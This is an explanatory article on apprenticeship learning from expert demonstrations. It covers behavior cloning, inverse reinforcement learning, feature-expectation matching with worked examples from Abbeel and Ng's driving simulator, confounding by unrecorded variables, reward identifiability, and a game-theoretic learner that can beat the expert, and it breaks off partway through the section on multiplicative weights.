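# Apprenticeship Learning from Expert Demonstrations When Hidden Variables Confound the Data

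## What does it take to learn from an expert without being told the reward?

In apprenticeship learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent called the learner picks up a skill by watching an expert. The demonstrations are recordings of the expert's observations and actions. They don't include rewards, so the learner isn't told how good any action was or what the expert was trying to achieve. The learner should still find a way of acting that earns about as much reward as the expert's, even though nobody has specified that reward. Standard methods guarantee this if the recordings include what influenced the expert's actions. If the expert reacted to something missing from the recordings, the demonstrations are confounded, and a learner can copy them exactly and still do badly. Explaining why requires some reinforcement learning and some causal inference, both illustrated here with the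 example of a driver on a highway.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) also uses highway driving to motivate the subject. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays clear of the curb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could state the weights, even though they could drive competently. Engineers in that position usually adjust the weights by hand until the behavior looks right, although showing someone how to drive is much easier.

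### The driver as a decision process

A Markov decision process is the usual model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a distribution D over starting states, a reward R(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

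Abbeel and Ng built a driving simulator of this kind. The car moves at a fixed 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic, and the simulation runs at ten steps a second. A state describes the road at one instant. Of the five actions, three steer the car into one of the lanes, and two take it off the road to the left or the right, which is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The value of the policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

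V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite, since rewards of at most 1 add up to at most 1/(1 − γ). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives rewards and looks for a policy of high value. An apprentice has trajectories from the expert's policy, π_E, instead of R.

### Copying the actions

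The obvious approach, called behavior cloning, is to treat every recorded pair of state and action as a labeled example and train a model to predict the action. An early success was the road-following network described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988), which took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a direction of travel. With the training techniques Pomerleau later described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the system learned to steer a modified Chevy van at speeds of up to 20 miles per hour after watching a human drive for less than five minutes.

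Supervised learning assumes that the model will meet the same kind of inputs in use as in training, and a cloned policy breaks that assumption by acting. Good drivers rarely drift onto the shoulder, so their demonstrations hold few examples of getting back from it. A clone that drifts slightly is now somewhere it has little data about, and its next error is likelier and may be larger. This is compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that it leads to a bound on the learner's loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put it this way: if J is the expected total cost over T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits,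 then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

The clone can make a mistake at each of T steps with probability ε, and after one mistake it may incur the full loss on every remaining step. Two minutes in the driving simulator is 1,200 steps, so an error rate of one in ten thousand allows an extra loss of 144 out of a possible 1,200. If the loss grew in proportion to T, the limit would be 0.12. The bound is a worst case, but some problems reach it. Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner drive and have the expert label the states it reaches, which requires an expert who is still available.

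Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the quadratic growth comes from the older analysis and its choice of loss. The number of demonstrations a clone needs does not depend on task length, for a fixed range of total reward, if the clone uses the same parameters at every time step and trains on the logarithmic loss. This loss penalizes the clone for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not grow with task length.

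For continuous actions, such as steering angles, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a much worse result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. In some problems, any smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert makes errors in use that are exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its errors on the expert's data, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. This is compatible with the result of Foster and colleagues, whose analysis needs an estimate of the expert's action probabilities so exact that no learner can get one for a deterministic expert with continuous actions. The exponential result also concerns worst cases, and a simulated walker need not be one. Simchowitz and colleagues list three ways to avoid the problem: policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies with richer randomness,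 and expert data that spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies the first and third.

If ε is zero, there is no error to compound, and the clone matches the expert's performance under the bound of Ross and colleagues. Confounding is a separate problem that can make a clone fail even when it has unlimited data and predicts the expert's actions as well as the recordings allow.

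### Inferring the reward

The other approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is to infer what the driver was trying to achieve. The learner finds a reward function under which the observed behavior is good, then plans for that reward. Ng and Russell (2000) formulated this problem for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy useless without making the reward any less valid. For example, a driver who moves to a heavier car still wants to avoid collisions, but should brake earlier.

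The data never determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any driver's behavior, as Parr (2024) notes in *Learning From Observing Behavior*. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by having their learner look for a policy that does about as well as the driver's on the true reward, without having to identify that reward. To do this, they had to assume something about the reward's form.

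### Feature expectations and the occupancy measure

The assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each feature φᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1. The designer supplies the features, but the weights w remain unknown. The driving simulator had fifteen features: five for the car's position across the road, including off-road left and off-road right, and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where a distance of zero means a collision.

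Put this reward into the definition of value. The weights are constants, so they come out of the sum and the expectation:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π ] = w·E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. With γ = 0.9 and two features, "in the right lane" and "in the left lane", a driver who never leaves the right lane has μ = (10, 0). One who switches lanes at every step, starting in the right lane, has μ of about (5.26, 4.74). If the hidden weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the first driver's value is 5 and the second's is about 1.68.

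The learner cannot do that last calculation because it doesn't know w, but it can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng did this from a single two-minute drive for each of five driving styles. Scaled to shares, the estimates for the politest style were about 0.60 for the right lane, 0.20 for the middle, 0.13 for the left and 0.07 off the road to the right, with no collisions. Any policy with the same feature expectations has the same value as the expert's under every possible w, so the learner only needs to match them and doesn't have to learn what the driver cared about.

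A more detailed account of the same behavior is the occupancy measure, the discounted number of times a policy visits each combination of state and action:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a | π)

Its entries add up to 1/(1 − γ). Grouping the visits by state and action, instead of by time, turns feature expectations into sums over it:

μ(π) = Σₛ,ₐ ρ_π(s, a) φ(s)

The value is the same sum with R(s) in place of φ(s). Two policies with different occupancy measures can have the same feature expectations, because the features discard detail. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case, in which the designer provides a separate feature for every state-action pair. Then μ and ρ are the same list of numbers, so matching one matches the other.

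We compute ρ by starting from D, spreading the probability over actions according to π and over next states according to T, multiplying by γ, repeating, and adding up the results. This calculation uses only D, π, T and γ.

### Seeing and doing

The symbol T(s′ | s, a) can mean either how often s′ came next in the recordings when the driver took action a in state s, or how often s′ would come next if the learner took action a in that state. Causal inference distinguishes the two, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sets out the vocabulary for decision problems.

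They start from a structural causal model, which has background variables with a probability distribution, observed variables, and one function for each observed variable that computes it from other variables. For a single decision on the highway, let S be the gap to the car ahead, X whether the driver changes lane, and Y how well things turn out. Let U be standing water in the current lane, which the driver feels through the steering wheel and the recording equipment misses. The functions are then

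S ← f_S(U_S),  X ← f_X(S, U),  Y ← f_Y(S, X, U)

where U_S is whatever else determines the gap. The causal diagram is the picture of who depends on whom. Here it has three nodes. Single arrows run from S to X, from S to Y and from X to Y, and a two-headed arrow joins X and Y, because both depend on the unrecorded water. An arrow only allows for an influence. The real assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which rules an influence out. A variable in the position of U, absent from the data and affecting both the expert's action and something that bears on the reward, is an unobserved confounder.

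Bareinboim and colleagues give a small medical example of how such a variable distorts the data. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Treatment 0 works for the youngest 40 percent of the population. Treatment 1 works for fewer, say the youngest 30 percent, so it is worse at every age where the choice matters. If the records omit age, they show that nobody on treatment 0 recovered, since all of them were old, while 37.5 percent of those on treatment 1 did. But giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40 percent, and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure 30 percent. The records make the worse treatment look better, and collecting more of them would not correct this.

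The first pair of figures are conditional probabilities from observation, P(Y | X = x), and the second pair are probabilities under intervention, P(Y | do(X = x)). For a whole policy, do(π) means replacing the function by which the expert chose actions with π, while leaving every other function and the background distribution unchanged. In the highway example, π picks lanes from the gap S alone. The water on the road still affects the outcome, but it no longer affects the lane choice. The learner's expected reward is E[Y | do(π)].

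The diagram shows where the observed association between an action and an outcome can differ from the action's effect. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, followed in either direction, and a backdoor path from X to Y is one that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Such a path makes action and outcome move together for reasons other than the action's effect. The highway diagram has two backdoor paths, X ← S → Y and X ← U → Y, the second of which is the two-headed arrow written out. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases where it has the same value, and this blocks a path that runs through the variable as these do. The learner can condition on the gap but not on the water.

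The learner should not condition on everything it recorded, because some of those variables may be colliders. A collider is a variable on a path that is a common effect of its two neighbors, so both arrows point into it. It blocks the path by default, but conditioning on it, or on anything it influences, opens the path.

Suppose the recordings also note whether a passenger phones ahead to warn of a delay. The passenger calls if the car set off late, or if a phone shows a jam that the driver does not know about. Setting off late makes the driver more aggressive, and the jam makes a crash more likely. The path is

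aggressive driving ← late start → call ← jam → crash

Suppose late starts and jams are independent, each with probability one half. Over all trips, aggressive driving is then uncorrelated with jams. Among trips with a call, the chance of a jam is still one half after a late start, but if the car left on time, a jam is certain because nothing else could explain the call. The relaxed drivers in this group are therefore always heading into jams, which makes relaxed driving look dangerous. Sorting the trips by whether there was a call created this association, even though the call itself had no effect on the driving or the traffic.

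### What the standard methods take for granted

Behavior cloning and feature matching, in their standard forms, assume that the learner records everything the expert acted on. The assumption is easy to miss because the notation uses the same s for the input to the expert's policy, π_E(a | s), and for what the learner records. Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL does mention, in passing, that one may assume the trajectories are perfectly observed.

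Strictly, a slightly weaker assumption is enough for these methods, because a whim that affects only the driver's choice of lane at one moment is just noise. The methods need there to be no unobserved confounder, shown as a two-headed arrow, between an action and the reward or a later state. If so, the transition frequencies in the recordings are the ones the learner will face when it acts. A clone that reproduces the expert's action probabilities in each state then has the same D, π and T as the expert, and so the same occupancy measure, feature expectations and value.

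With a confounder, the argument fails at the transition table T. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a manager's operating errors affect both the ordering decision and the next day's stock. In the records, shelves are full the morning after a day with no stock and no order 10 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when an agent decides by itself not to order. A planner that took T from the records would therefore use the wrong probabilities.

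How safe the assumption is depends largely on the expert. A trained program that gets the same inputs as the learner satisfies it by construction, and simulated tests often use such experts. Human drivers hear horns, read other drivers' faces and know the road, and a log is unlikely to record all of that.

How does a learner find a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations when the recordings contain everything that matters? And what can it still safely learn from them when they don't?

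## How does matching feature expectations reproduce an expert's performance?

Many rewards fit an expert's behavior besides the zero reward and rescaled copies of the true one. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and they called the problem degeneracy because there are so many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a policy can even be optimal under two substantively different rewards. A driver who starts in the right lane and never leaves it may like that lane or may dislike changing lanes, and we can't determine which from more recordings of the same trip.

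Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit the observed policy. They took the reward that best separates that policy from its alternatives, and a linear program can find it. Abbeel and Ng also separated the expert from the alternatives, but they did so to find where the learner still falls short.

### From matched features to matched value

Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner has a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. Suppose also that the absolute values of the hidden weights add up to at most 1, written ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. Since every feature lies between 0 and 1, this just keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Then

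|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The equality follows from V = w·μ. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because a vector's Euclidean length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. As with exact matching, the same policy works for every admissible reward, and the expert doesn't have to be optimal for any of them.

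The remaining problem is geometric. Every policy has a point μ(π) in a space with k dimensions, one per feature, and the learner needs a policy whose point is near μ_E. There are too many policies to list, since an environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic ones. Planning takes much less computation. Given a weight vector w, ordinary reinforcement learning finds the policy with the largest w·μ(π), whose point lies farthest in the direction w. Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms rely on this operation alone. Unlike behavior cloning, it requires a model or simulator of the environment.

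### The max-margin version

Abbeel and Ng's first algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Pick any policy π(0) and compute its feature expectations μ(0).
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise plan for the reward w·φ(s), add the resulting policy to the collection along with its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

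The margin in step 2 is

t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of minⱼ w·(μ_E − μ(j))

A support vector machine, a standard classifier, does this same calculation to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here one group is the expert's single point and the other is the learner's collection. The limit on the Euclidean length of w makes the calculation a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell used a linear one.

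When the algorithm stops, for any given w, some policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert. Which one depends on w, which the learner doesn't know. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to choose a policy. A designer can test the policies and pick an acceptable one, and Carathéodory's theorem on weighted averages implies that at most k + 1 of them need testing. Alternatively, the learner can compute the weighted average of the points μ(j) that lies nearest to μ_E, which is at most ε away. It then uses the weights λⱼ as probabilities to draw one policy at the start of each episode, and follows that policy throughout the episode. Because expectations are linear, this mixed policy has feature expectations Σⱼ λⱼ μ(j).

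The output has to be a mixture because the planner returns deterministic policies, whose points include all the corners of the region that policies can reach, and the expert's point may lie well inside it. A driver who spends half the time in each of two lanes is matched by a coin toss between "always right" and "always left". No single trip then looks like the driver's. For any reward built from the lane features this makes no difference, but passengers might notice. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn such a mixture into one stationary policy, which depends only on the current state:

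π̂(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s, a) / Σₐ Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s, a)

Here ρⱼ is the occupancy measure of the j-th policy. In each state, the new policy chooses each action as often as the mixture does when it visits that state, and it has the same feature expectations as the mixture.

### The projection version, with numbers

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm needs no quadratic program. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the remaining shortfall as the reward, w = μ_E − μ̄. The planner returns a policy with feature expectations μ(i), and the algorithm moves μ̄ along the line toward μ(i), to the place on it nearest to μ_E:

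μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ(i) − μ̄),  α = (μ(i) − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ(i) − μ̄‖₂²

The new policy gets probability α in the mixture, and the older ones share the remaining 1 − α in their previous proportions.

An example environment has two features and only three deterministic policies, with feature expectations (0, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 3). The expert is at μ_E = (2, 1) and the learner starts at (0, 0), a distance of 2.24 away. The first weight vector is (2, 1). The policy at (3, 0) scores 6 under these weights and the one at (1, 3) scores 5, so the planner returns (3, 0). The nearest point to the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 0) is (2, 0), two thirds of the way along, which reduces the distance to 1.

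The shortfall is now (0, 1), all of it in the second feature, and the planner returns a policy with feature expectations (1, 3). A step of α = 3/10 moves the learner's feature expectations to (1.7, 0.9), which is 0.32 from the expert's. The step multiplies the starting policy's probability by 0.7, reducing it from 1/3 to 0.23. The policy at (3, 0) now has probability 0.47, and the newest has 0.30. If the hidden weights are (0.5, −0.5), the expert's value is 0.5 and the learner's is 0.4, so the gap of 0.1 is well inside the bound.

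After that, progress slows. The planner returns (3, 0) again, then (1, 3) again, and the distance falls from 0.32 to 0.25 to 0.21. The max-margin version would already have finished, because the expert's point lies inside the triangle formed by the three policies, and mixing them with probabilities of 1/9, 5/9 and 3/9 reproduces it exactly. The projection version is slower because it still gives the starting policy a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.11, and each step can reduce that probability by only a fraction.

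*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identifies the projection version as the algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimizing a convex function over a convex set, applied to the squared distance from μ_E. This algorithm is known to converge slowly, and the standard remedy is an "away step", which takes probability off a policy that worsens the match. With away steps the distance shrinks geometrically, so the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε). The rate depends on the shape of the region of feature expectations that policies can reach, and the paper leaves open how to bound the rate from the properties of the decision process. In tests on a small gridworld and a driving simulator, away steps had a clear advantage.

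*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) relates the max-margin version to a variant of Frank–Wolfe that recomputes all the probabilities in every round, and says this gives it a better theoretical convergence rate. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, the two versions converged at similar speeds and the projection version did slightly better, contrary to the 2021 paper's claim that they had observed the max-margin version's advantage in practice.

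### How many iterations, and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions reach t ≤ ε after at most

O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The proof follows a single step, and slightly rearranged it goes like this. Let d be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E, and let v = μ(i) − μ̄ be the direction of the step. The planner found the farthest reachable point in the direction of the expert. The expert's own point is reachable, so the new point lies at least as far in that direction, which means v·(μ_E − μ̄) ≥ d². By Pythagoras, the squared distance from μ_E to the line along v is then at most d²(1 − d²/‖v‖₂²). Feature expectations all lie in a cube with sides of length 1/(1−γ), whose diagonal is √k/(1−γ), so v can't be longer than that. While d is still above ε, every step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most

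1 − (1−γ)²ε²/k

The initial distance is also at most √k/(1−γ), and counting the steps needed to reduce it to ε gives the bound. (The printed lemma has k where the diagonal should be √k, which would give k² in the bound, but the proof of the theorem uses the right value.) The max-margin version moves to the nearest point in the convex hull of the whole collection, so it does at least as well in each step.

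The bound is polynomial but can still be very large. With 64 features and a target of ε = 0.01/(1−γ), the constants in the proof allow up to about 8.6 million planning problems, whereas Abbeel and Ng ran their experiments for 30 iterations. The analysis by Zahavy and colleagues removes the logarithmic factor from the bound but leaves the other factors unchanged.

All this assumes that the learner knows μ_E exactly. In practice it averages over m demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng proved that

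m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

are enough for the learner to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m bounded quantities is likely to stray from its true mean. Applying it to each feature, and adding up the chances that any one of the k estimates is off by more than ε/(2√k), shows that the whole vector is probably within ε/2 of the truth. The algorithm may use up the other ε/2. Demonstrations can't go on forever either, but cutting them off after log(ε(1−γ))/log γ steps costs at most another ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 44 steps.

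The required number of demonstrations, m, depends on the number of features but not the number of states, so a huge environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same number of features. Even so, with 15 features, it still takes about 19,000 demonstrations to keep the error within a tenth of the largest possible value with 95 percent confidence. The error falls only as 1/√m. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) obtained a rate of 1/n in the number n of demonstrations, for linear rewards and a learner that is also rewarded for randomness in its actions. That rate applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learner's trajectories differ in distribution from the expert's, in excess of the lowest divergence the chosen features allow. Even when the features allow a perfect fit, a divergence of order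 1/n by itself only guarantees a gap in value of order 1/√n, so the two results are closer than their rates suggest.

When μ_E is estimated, no policy may have exactly those feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's full proof shows convergence to a small ball around the estimate in this case. Zahavy and colleagues point out that α must then be kept between 0 and 1, or the mixture would have negative probabilities.

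The features may be incomplete. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + η(s), where η is the part the features can't express. A policy's discounted total of η is at most ‖η‖∞/(1−γ) in size, where ‖η‖∞ is the largest value of |η(s)|. The learner and the expert could differ by twice that, so the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2‖η‖∞/(1−γ). Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation and write it as O(‖η‖∞). That notation omits the factor 2/(1−γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9, so an omission worth 0.05 per step can widen the gap by up to 1, out of a largest possible value of 10.

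### The experiments of 2004

The first test was a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which each move failed 30 percent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 square regions with one feature each and gave about a tenth of the regions a positive reward. The expert was an optimal policy. They compared their method with three simple imitators. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two used one rule per region, based on how often the expert took each action there. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the first imitator needed. The two regional imitators never reached that level, because one rule per region can't express the expert's policy.

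The comparison somewhat favors the method. The apprentice had an exact model of the grid and knew the regions in which reward was constant, while the cell-by-cell imitator had no way to generalize between cells. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy in the collection, which can't be identified without the true reward. Still, the result shows how much a short, correct list of features can reduce the need for demonstrations.

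In the driving simulator, one of the two authors demonstrated the five styles. "Nice" avoided collisions above all and then preferred lanes further to the right. "Nasty" hit as many cars as possible. Two styles kept to the right: in one, the driver left the road to avoid cars, and in the other, he drove off-road and returned to hit them. The last style kept to the middle lane and ignored the traffic. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 iterations, picked a policy by inspection, and judged that it captured the style. They had no true reward to score the policies against, but they published feature expectations for the driver and the learner. Three pairs are shown below.

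| Style | Driver or learner | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Driver | 0.000 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.598 | 0.066 |
| Nice | Learner | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.229 | 0.604 | 0.076 |
| Nasty | Driver | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.467 | 0.470 | 0.000 |
| Nasty | Learner | 0.133 | 0.105 | 0.320 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| Right lane nasty | Driver | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.291 | 0.706 |
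| Right lane nasty | Learner | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.267 | 0.733 |

The match is close for the nice driver and fairly loose for the nasty one. If the nasty driver had cared only about being in the middle lane, the learner would have earned 0.32 and the driver 0.47. This may be partly because the matching guarantee covers the mixture of policies, while the learner's policy was a single one picked from the collection by inspection. The experiment was persuasive in 2004 as a demonstration that two minutes of driving can convey a style, but it did not measure performance.

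### Why the reward can stay unknown

The algorithm doesn't converge on the driver's reward, although Abbeel and Ng describe the choice of w as an inverse reinforcement learning step. In the worked example, w went from (2, 1) to (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.1). It shrinks toward zero as the mixture's feature expectations approach the expert's, and a zero reward would explain any behavior. The weights from the driving experiment mostly look sensible. Collisions have a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one. But the middle-lane driver was supposed to be indifferent to other cars, and its weights reward collisions slightly, at +0.009. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about these numbers.

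*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of the field that this doesn't matter for imitation. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to learn a person's goals or reuse the reward elsewhere. Later work has established how much of the reward can be recovered.

Much depends on how the expert acts. A perfectly optimal expert reveals only which actions are best. An expert who takes better actions more often, in a known way, also reveals by how much they are better. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied experts who maximize reward plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of their choices, an assumption they share with maximum-entropy methods. Even if the learner knows such an expert's policy π exactly, it can assign any number v(s) to each state, and the reward

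f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

will explain the policy perfectly. With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward has 500 entries. The policy supplies 400 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and so 100 remain free. What the policy can't reveal is how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much lies in where it leads.

This freedom is harmless in the environment where the learner inferred the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any reward that fits such an expert ranks all policies in that environment exactly as the true reward does. If the expert is optimal, however, the learner can recover the best policies but usually not the ranking of the others.

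The guarantee does not hold in a different environment. Suppose braking stops the car 90 percent of the time and makes it skid 10 percent of the time, and the true reward for both outcomes is 0. A reward of +1 for stopping and −9 for skidding has the same average, so observing behavior on this road cannot distinguish it from the true reward. If skids become twice as likely, the false reward averages −1 and braking looks bad. With rewards of +1,000 and −9,000, a tiny change in the road would be enough. Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general: if the transition probabilities differ at all, even in one state, a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can be as wrong as possible in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the actions have no effect on what happens next. This qualifies the usual argument for inferring rewards, which is that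 they transfer to new conditions better than policies do. The driver's true reward would still apply in a heavier car, but the inferred reward might not.

Cao and colleagues showed that observing the expert under two discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, determines the reward up to an added constant. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that two rewards that lead to the same behavior in every possible task can differ only by such a constant. With only one environment, the learner needs assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a time-varying form of the formula above and selects among the rewards that fit by assuming that the true one is sparse or low-rank. Restricting the reward to a short list of features is also an assumption. For linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that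 the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, although their error measure excludes directions in which the behavior is uninformative.

### A bad expert makes a bad learner

The inequality |V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ ε means that the learner's performance can be at most ε better or worse than the expert's.

Suppose that the two features in the worked example are collisions and time spent off the road, and that the hidden weight on each is −0.5. The expert at (2, 1) has a value of −1.5. The learner's arbitrary initial policy, at (0, 0), has a value of 0, the highest possible. The first round of matching lowers the learner's value to −1, and the second lowers it to −1.3. The learner gets worse as its value approaches the expert's, as the theorem guarantees. The same thing happened in practice with the nasty driving style, where the learner crashed slightly more than the expert.

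Under any reward, some policy in the collection is at most ε worse than the expert, and it may be much better. A designer who inspects the collection might therefore find the good policy, provided they can recognize good driving. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) abandons matching and uses several imperfect demonstrators. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's behavior is within an assumed margin of optimal.

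Knowledge of which features are good or bad is often a simpler source of help. Someone who lists collisions as a feature presumably knows that they are bad, but matching feature expectations doesn't use this knowledge. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) uses it in a multiplicative-weights algorithm whose learner can outperform the expert.

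## How can a learner do better than the expert it watches?

Feature matching keeps the learner as close to a bad expert as to a good one. Syed and Schapire instead had the learner try to outperform the expert by as much as possible under the least favorable reward. This requires the designer to define every feature so that more of it is never worse. A collision feature, for example, must be higher when the car isn't touching anything. The hidden weights are then nonnegative, and Syed and Schapire also scale them to add up to 1. The features can range from −1 to 1.

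### A game over the reward

Imagine an adversary who sees the learner's mixed policy ψ and then picks the weights w that make it look worst next to the expert. The learner wants the policy that does best against this adversary, and its margin is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The learner and the adversary play a zero-sum game, where whatever one gains the other loses, and v* is the value of the game. The true weights are among the adversary's options, so a learner that achieves v* beats the expert by at least v* under the true reward, whatever it is.

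The game has a matrix with one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy. Its entries are

G(i, j) = μⱼ(i) − μ_E(i)

which is how far policy j is ahead of the expert on feature i. Because the weights add up to 1, they work like probabilities over the rows, just as a mixed policy assigns probabilities to the columns.

Take the small environment from the previous section, with three policies at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 3) and an expert at (2, 1), and suppose that both features are good. The matrix is then

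| | Policy at (0, 0) | Policy at (3, 0) | Policy at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Every column has a negative entry, so each policy by itself can lose to the expert. But a learner that follows the second policy with probability 3/5 and the third with probability 2/5 has feature expectations of (2.2, 1.2), which beats the expert by 0.2 on both features. No learner can guarantee a larger margin, because under the weights (0.6, 0.4) no policy beats the expert by more than 0.2, so the game value is 0.2. Exact matching would have given the learner the expert's feature expectations of (2, 1).

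The game value is never negative. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the order of play makes no difference in such a game:

max over ψ of min over w = min over w of max over ψ

On the right-hand side, the adversary chooses a reward first, and the learner responds with the best policy for it. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert. The learner can therefore guarantee a margin of at least 0, even if the expert randomizes its actions and the learner can mix only deterministic policies.

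If the game value is positive, some mixed policy is ahead of the expert on every feature, and Syed and Schapire say that it dominates the expert. A bad enough expert is easy to dominate, as the small environment shows when the two features are collisions and time off the road. There, matching pulled a harmless learner at (0, 0) toward an expert at (2, 1). In the game, the designer first negates both features, which puts the expert at (−2, −1). The policy at (0, 0) is now ahead by 2 on one feature and by 1 on the other, and the game value is 1, so the learner keeps the harmless policy.

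### Multiplicative weights

A linear program can solve a small game, but this matrix has |A|^|S| columns, which is over a quadrillion for a 5 by 5 grid with four actions. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave a method that never has to list the columns. They derived it from earlier work by Littlestone and Warmuth on combining predictions.

*The Multiplicative Weights Update method* introduces the idea with forecasters who predict each morning whether a stock will rise or fall. An investor starts by giving each forecaster the same weight, and after every wrong prediction multiplies that forecaster's weight by a number slightly below 1. The investor doesn't know in advance who the best forecaster is, but the weights shift toward those with good records. This works even if an adversary chooses the price movements to hurt the investor.

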